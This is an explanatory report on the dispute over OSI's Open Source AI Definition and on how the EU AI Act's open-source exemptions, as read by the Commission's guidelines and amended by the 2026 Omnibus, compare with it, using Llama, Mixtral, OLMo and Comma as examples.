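EleutherAI and its partners met the harder standard in June 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as the same-size versions of Llama 1 and the then almost two-year-old Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power.

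More openly licensed text has appeared since. The company Pleias released Common Corpus 2.5 in February 2026, according to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion run by EOLE, a European open source law event. The corpus holds about 2.27 trillion tokens that Pleias describes as public domain or permissively licensed, a little over a third of what AI2 used for OLMo 2 32B.

These projects disprove Bdeir's claim as she worded it. A weaker version still holds, because the builders of the strongest models haven't joined them. Participants at EOLE's June 2026 workshop still counted few fully open models, naming OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus, and said people did not yet see them as frontier models. Data licences can't explain the whole gap. Participants also pointed to the heavy subsidies behind leading proprietary models, and having more open text wouldn't cover computing costs.

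### Haste and company influence

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) own report on the drafting supports the criticism that the process was rushed. OSI wrote that the rapid pace "occasionally hindered consensus building" and recommended a longer timeline for future projects. The report also lists divergent opinions without comment, including complaints that the process was undemocratic, the selection of volunteers was biased, and the results showed no consensus.

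The evidence that the process favoured companies is weaker. Kuhn noted that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had been the "Thought Leader" for OSI's first project on AI. According to the affiliations OSI published, six of the 32 people in the working groups worked for Intel, Meta, Google, Samsung or Microsoft, which is far from a majority. Some companies whose employees took part complained that the drafting moved too fast for them to get an official position approved.

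Kuhn asked where the painters, novelists and musicians were, since developers train models on their work. OSI had required support from "subjects", the people whom AI affects, and estimated that nearly all its volunteers qualified because someone had probably used their data. Almost anyone online would qualify by that standard, so the requirement did not ensure that artists were represented.

### Meta and degrees of openness

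Meta rejected the Definition at launch for being too restrictive. According to Maffulli, Meta's position was that several definitions of open source AI exist, so its own is as good as anyone's. He accused some critics who wanted a stricter definition of helping Meta make that case. They may have helped Meta, but his accusation doesn't answer their objections.

Meta's objection to the data clause matters less because its licences, which have restricted what people may do with its models, also keep them outside the definition. EOLE reports that when Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, the licence again included commercial restrictions. Meta's announcement called the model "open-weight", the term OSI would use.

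Other people object to any yes-or-no test. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (August 2026), Mark Surman presented a framework that treats openness as "a gradient rather than a binary". It describes the openness of a system's data, code, weights and documentation separately, and doesn't prescribe a correct level. Two years earlier, Mozilla had praised the Definition's binary form for its precision.

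OSI replies that open source is a threshold. Linux and BSD have very different licences, but both are open source because both meet the minimum. A system can be graded on its openness and still have to meet a threshold to be called open source. The G7's digital ministers combined the two approaches in a paper on AI openness that they approved in May 2026. According to *The G7 on Open Source vs. Open Weights*, the paper states that openness "is not binary" and sorts AI projects into four tiers.

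In one tier, open source AI, developers may withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and must then provide information about what is missing, according to EOLE's summary. The hospital would qualify, but a company withholding a dataset it could publish would not. OSI contributed to the paper, and this rule is close to the one OSI said in October 2024 that it intended to write.

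### The campaign to repeal the Definition

Kuhn had promised to run for OSI's board to get the Definition repealed and reissued as recommendations. In early 2025 he stood for a seat that affiliated organisations vote on, on a joint platform with Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI director. Faraone, who also opposed the Definition, ran for an individual members' seat to avoid splitting the affiliates' vote, according to FOSS Force (2025).

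The dispute then shifted from training data to election rules. In *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, Kuhn (2025) wrote that after voting closed, OSI gave candidates 47 hours to sign its board agreement, before they knew the results. He said OSI's chair had earlier assured candidates that only the winners would need to sign. The agreement obliged directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", so a director elected to repeal the Definition would have had to support it publicly until the board reversed its decision. Kuhn and Fontana crossed out that clause and signed the rest.

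OSI ruled them ineligible. Its officers explained in Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* that the agreement had existed in that form for five years and that every sitting director had signed it. Another candidate, Bentley Hensel, returned the agreement late. OSI's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) reports 48 affiliate and 159 individual ballots. The count excluded all three candidates. One of the winners, Carlo Piana, had helped write the Definition.

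A petition covered by FOSS Force asked for the full vote count, without which nobody can say how much support repeal had among OSI's voters. Even if Kuhn and Fontana had won, they could not have forced repeal, because they would have held only two of twelve board seats and the board treats the polls as advisory. OSI admitted in April 2025 that its supporters needed better ways to be heard than elections. It later paused the 2026 board election to rethink how it chooses directors, according to its *2026 OSI Elections Update*, so opponents could not seek election to the board that year.

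Sam Johnston, who had criticised Mozilla's endorsement, promoted a rival standard, the Open Weight Definition. His Open Source Alliance launched it at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 (Open Source Alliance, *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”*, 2025). Version 0.1 of the draft, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, adapts OSI's definition of open source software to model weights. It reserves "open source" for models whose training data is available and suitably licensed, and calls the others "open weight".

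OSI has discussed revising the Definition. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) describes an October 2025 conference session that would include news of recommendations to OSI's board for an updated version. Maffulli, who had led the drafting, had left OSI by then. In autumn 2026, OSI began a series of small meetings on the Definition's future, including one scheduled in Raleigh on 21 October and another in Barcelona on 27 October, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

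These discussions have not yet produced a new version. When the Open Source Initiative published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December 2026, its website still listed version 1.0, with the data clause the board adopted in 2024.

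## Does the Definition decide who gets open-source exemptions in law?

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source AI from part of its rules, but it uses its own test of what counts as open source. That test is looser than the Definition on training data and stricter on monetization, and OSI has no say in who qualifies. Mozilla had hoped regulators could point to a standard like OSI's. Officials have since taken up some of OSI's ideas, but the Act does not refer to the Definition.

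A legal exemption for open-source models saves a company money by letting it skip paperwork that its competitors must produce, so companies have a reason to stretch the term "open source". A loose test exempts companies that share very little, while a strict one leaves small projects with duties that legislators meant to spare them.

The Act dates from June 2024, four months before version 1.0 of the Definition. Jordan Maris prepared the slides *Why Europe needs the OSAID* as OSI's EU policy analyst. In them, he recounts a conversation in Brussels with an adviser to a member of the European Parliament. The adviser said that lawmakers had added an exemption for open source AI and now "everybody is wondering" what open source AI is. Maris calls the result "an imprecise exemption" that companies have exploited for openwashing.

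### Which duties the Act removes

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the language model that generates its answers is a general-purpose model.

Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, with three exceptions. The Act still applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants, to practices that Article 5 bans, and to systems covered by the transparency rules in Article 50. Under those rules, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and AI-generated text, images, audio and video must be marked as artificial. Most generative AI products therefore stay within the Act whatever their licence. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the open-source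 exemptions "are not blank cheques". The Article 2(12) exemption is more useful for something like an open-source spam filter.

Providers of general-purpose models get a different and narrower exemption. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) free them from three duties:

- writing technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, which the EU's AI Office can request
- preparing information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems
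- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders who have opted out of having their work used. They must also publish a summary of their training content, following the AI Office's template, and cooperate with the authorities.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the copyright and data duties remain because releasing a model under an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. OSI makes much the same argument against calling open-weight models open source. But the EU responded by requiring a data summary from every provider, open or closed, rather than by including data in its test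 for openness. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the outcome a "hybrid regime" and the Act's idea of open source "minimalist", since it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of replicating the model.

Models with systemic risk are not exempt from these duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can add other models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

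The Act's preamble justifies the exemptions partly by the transparency that comes from publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information. That argument supports dropping some paperwork but not safety duties, because people can't tell from published weights whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities. The Commission's guidelines state only that an open licence is "not sufficient" to exempt a provider at this level.

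### The Commission's conditions

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models and will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Paragraphs 72 to 92 set conditions on the licence, monetisation and what the provider publishes.

To qualify, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission lists four disqualifying restrictions: limits to non-commercial or research use, bans on redistribution, extra licensing above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. A provider may require attribution, and may require people who share modified versions to do so under the same or comparable terms. For safety reasons, it may also verify users' identities before they download the model, as long as it doesn't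 discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

The guidelines are not quite consistent on safety restrictions. Paragraph 80 allows no limits on use beyond attribution and share-alike terms, but paragraph 84 lets licensors restrict uses that would pose "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights" if the restrictions are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. Paragraph 84 probably prevails because it deals with safety specifically. It could help a model with a restrictive licence, such as BLOOM, qualify for the exemptions.

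The Commission also says that free and open-source licensing "makes use of copyright". OSI avoided assuming that copyright covers weights. If a court decided that it doesn't, the Commission would need to rewrite this part of its guidelines.

The ban on monetisation covers more than charging for downloads. A provider loses the exemption if people must buy support to access the model, or if it offers the model only on its own platform and charges for entry or shows paid advertising there. It also loses the exemption if it collects personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. Optional paid services are allowed, including premium versions with advanced features, as long as the model remains free and usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation.

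Finally, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to integrate it into a system. Under the guidelines, the exemption does not require training code or anything like the Definition's data information.

### The two tests side by side

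| | The Definition, version 1.0 | The AI Act's exemption for models, as the Commission reads it | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes of use | Any purpose | Any purpose, apart from proportionate safety restrictions | Definition |
| Limits on commercial use or number of users | Forbidden | Forbidden | Neither |
| Share-alike terms | Allowed | Allowed | Neither |
| Business model | No specific rule | No payment for access, use, modification or distribution, and no compulsory paid services | AI Act |
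| Users' personal data | No specific rule | Collecting it counts as monetisation unless strictly for security | AI Act |
| Weights | Must be available | Must be public | Neither |
| Information on usage | No separate requirement | Inputs, outputs, capabilities, limitations and integration | AI Act |
| Training code | Complete code | No requirement | Definition |
| Training data | Complete description and lists of sources | Not a condition, though every provider owes a public summary | Definition |
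| Scale | No limit | No relief for models with systemic risk | AI Act |
| Who decides | OSI approves legal terms but does not certify systems | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | |

A model can therefore pass either test and fail the other. A developer that published everything OSI requires would still not qualify for the exemption if its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. It would also lose the exemption if it required people to provide personal data for marketing before downloading the weights.

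### Three models

Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence from Meta. This clause fails the Definition, which requires everyone to be free to use the system, and matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying restriction. A Llama model with such a clause therefore gets no exemption, and Meta must provide the full set of documents.

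The Act and the Definition give different results for a model whose developer uses a permissive licence, publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, charges nothing, and keeps the training data and code private. If the model is below the systemic-risk level, it qualifies under the Act but fails the Definition. Mistral's Mixtral, which has a permissive Apache licence but failed OSI's review, is roughly this kind of model. The developer would still have to publish the summary of training content, which would tell outsiders something about the data, but probably not enough to build an equivalent system.

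AI2's OLMo should pass both, and an earlier version passed OSI's review. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per training token. For OLMo 2 32B, that is 6 × 32 billion parameters × 6 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is above 10²³, the level at which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose, and well below the systemic-risk level.

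AI2 gets the same legal relief as the developer that kept its data private. The relief may even help AI2 less, because AI2 has already done much of the documentation work by publishing its code, data and test results. A developer that discloses little avoids both writing the documentation and showing it to the AI Office. The Act gives neither developer a legal reason to move from open weights to the fuller disclosure that OSI and Mozilla want.

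Many of the most open models may not need the exemption. The same arithmetic puts the larger Comma training run, with seven billion parameters and two trillion tokens, at about 8.4 × 10²² floating-point operations, just under the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission proposed a lower threshold during its consultation, but raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. AI2 might also argue that it doesn't supply OLMo "in the course of a commercial activity", which is part of the Act's definition of making a model available on the market.

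Someone who modifies an open model can also become a provider, but only if the modification is very large, normally taking more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Their documentation and copyright duties then cover only the modification. If they release the modified model under a closed licence, which many open licences allow, they presumably can't rely on the original developer's exemption.

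### Changes in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not change the open-source exemptions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the wording of Articles 2(12), 53(2) or 54(6). The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* also marks no amendment to the exemption there.

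The Omnibus did change the rules around Article 2(12) by adding a ban to Article 5 on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems meant for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. An open-source licence doesn't exempt an image generator from the ban. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

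The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, mentions open-source releases in connection with this ban. It says that when people get round a system's safeguards, any corrective measures expected of the provider should be reasonable given how it distributed the system. A developer can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded. The preamble also lists "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards. Writing such a restriction into the licence would break the Definition's rule on freedom of use, but developers can use other safeguards on the list, such as cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse.

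The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The Act still covers open-source systems in those categories.

Newer guidance doesn't appear to have changed the test for models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same 10²³ threshold and an exemption on the same terms. It dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, while the Commission's own document is from July 2025.

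A provider that wrongly claims the exemption now risks a fine. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that build on a model can also report its provider for breaching Articles 53 to 55, through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A company that asked for documentation and was told the model was exempt as open source could use this channel to challenge the claim. The Commission would then judge the claim by its own guidelines, not by the Definition.

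### What OSI has achieved with lawmakers

Maris told an OSI town hall that there were only two visions of open source AI in Brussels, "Meta's, and the OSAID", but the Commission's guidelines match neither. As OSI wanted, they reject the user thresholds that Meta favours, but they don't require the data information or training code that the OSAID requires. Where the guidelines agree with OSI, that doesn't show that its lobbying was the cause, because they don't credit OSI with the licence conditions and the Commission received input from hundreds of participants.

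In the same slides, Maris describes the Definition as requiring developers to share all the training data they legally and technically can. Version 1.0 contains no such rule. A lawmaker who relied on that description and cited the Definition in a statute would get a weaker standard than expected.

OSI has a better case that it influenced the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OSI applied to join the drafting in August 2024. Early drafts required providers to adopt acceptable use policies and prohibit some uses of their models, which would have conflicted with the freedom to use open source for any purpose. OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* reports that the organisation objected to the first draft, saw no improvement in the second, and then wrote to the chairs with like-minded organisations.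 The third draft, in March 2025, made the policies optional and exempted open source AI from having to prohibit certain uses.

The timing supports OSI's account, though other groups also signed the letter and OSI is describing its own success. The change had little to do with the Definition's most disputed clause, because OSI based its objection on a much older rule in its software definition, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. The Code has limited legal force, since a provider can show compliance in other ways.

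The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also made a practical argument in 2025 for putting data information into law, which is that developers who build on someone else's model may have to check for bias, copyright problems and poor-quality data, and can't do so properly without knowing how the model was trained. Requiring the data itself would be harder in Europe, where copyright law lets developers train on protected works under certain conditions but doesn't let them redistribute those works. The Act's public summary partly meets these developers' need for training information, but the Act also excuses open-source providers from preparing the fuller documentation for companies that build on their models.

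OSI is still introducing people in Washington to the Definition. In an early 2026 talk, transcribed in OSI's *Open Source Software, Public Policy, and the Stakes of Getting It Right*, its senior US policy manager, Katie Steen-James, called awareness one of the biggest challenges. OSI meets lawmakers, answers federal consultations and encourages officials to use the Definition as a foundation for AI policy. It also follows state bills, some of which would restrict how people use AI systems, with no exception for open source. Steen-James mentioned provisions on open source and open models in the White House's AI Action Plan, but named no federal or state law that cites the Definition. The analyst firm RedMonk wrote around the start of June 2026 that adoption of the Definition "has been minimal".

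The clearest official use of OSI's ideas is the G7's May 2026 paper on AI openness. The G7 (2026) ministers' declaration welcomed OSI's "valuable contribution" to it. According to the Open Source Initiative, the paper's criteria for open source AI "broadly follow" the Definition, apart from the stricter rule on withholding data. The paper reserves "Open Weights" for models under an open source licence and uses "Weights Available" for those under proprietary terms. A Llama model with a user threshold would be "Weights Available", the permissively licensed model with private data would be "Open Weights", and OLMo would probably count as open source AI. The labels create no exemptions, but they distinguish OLMo from the model with private data, whereas the AI Act treats the two alike.
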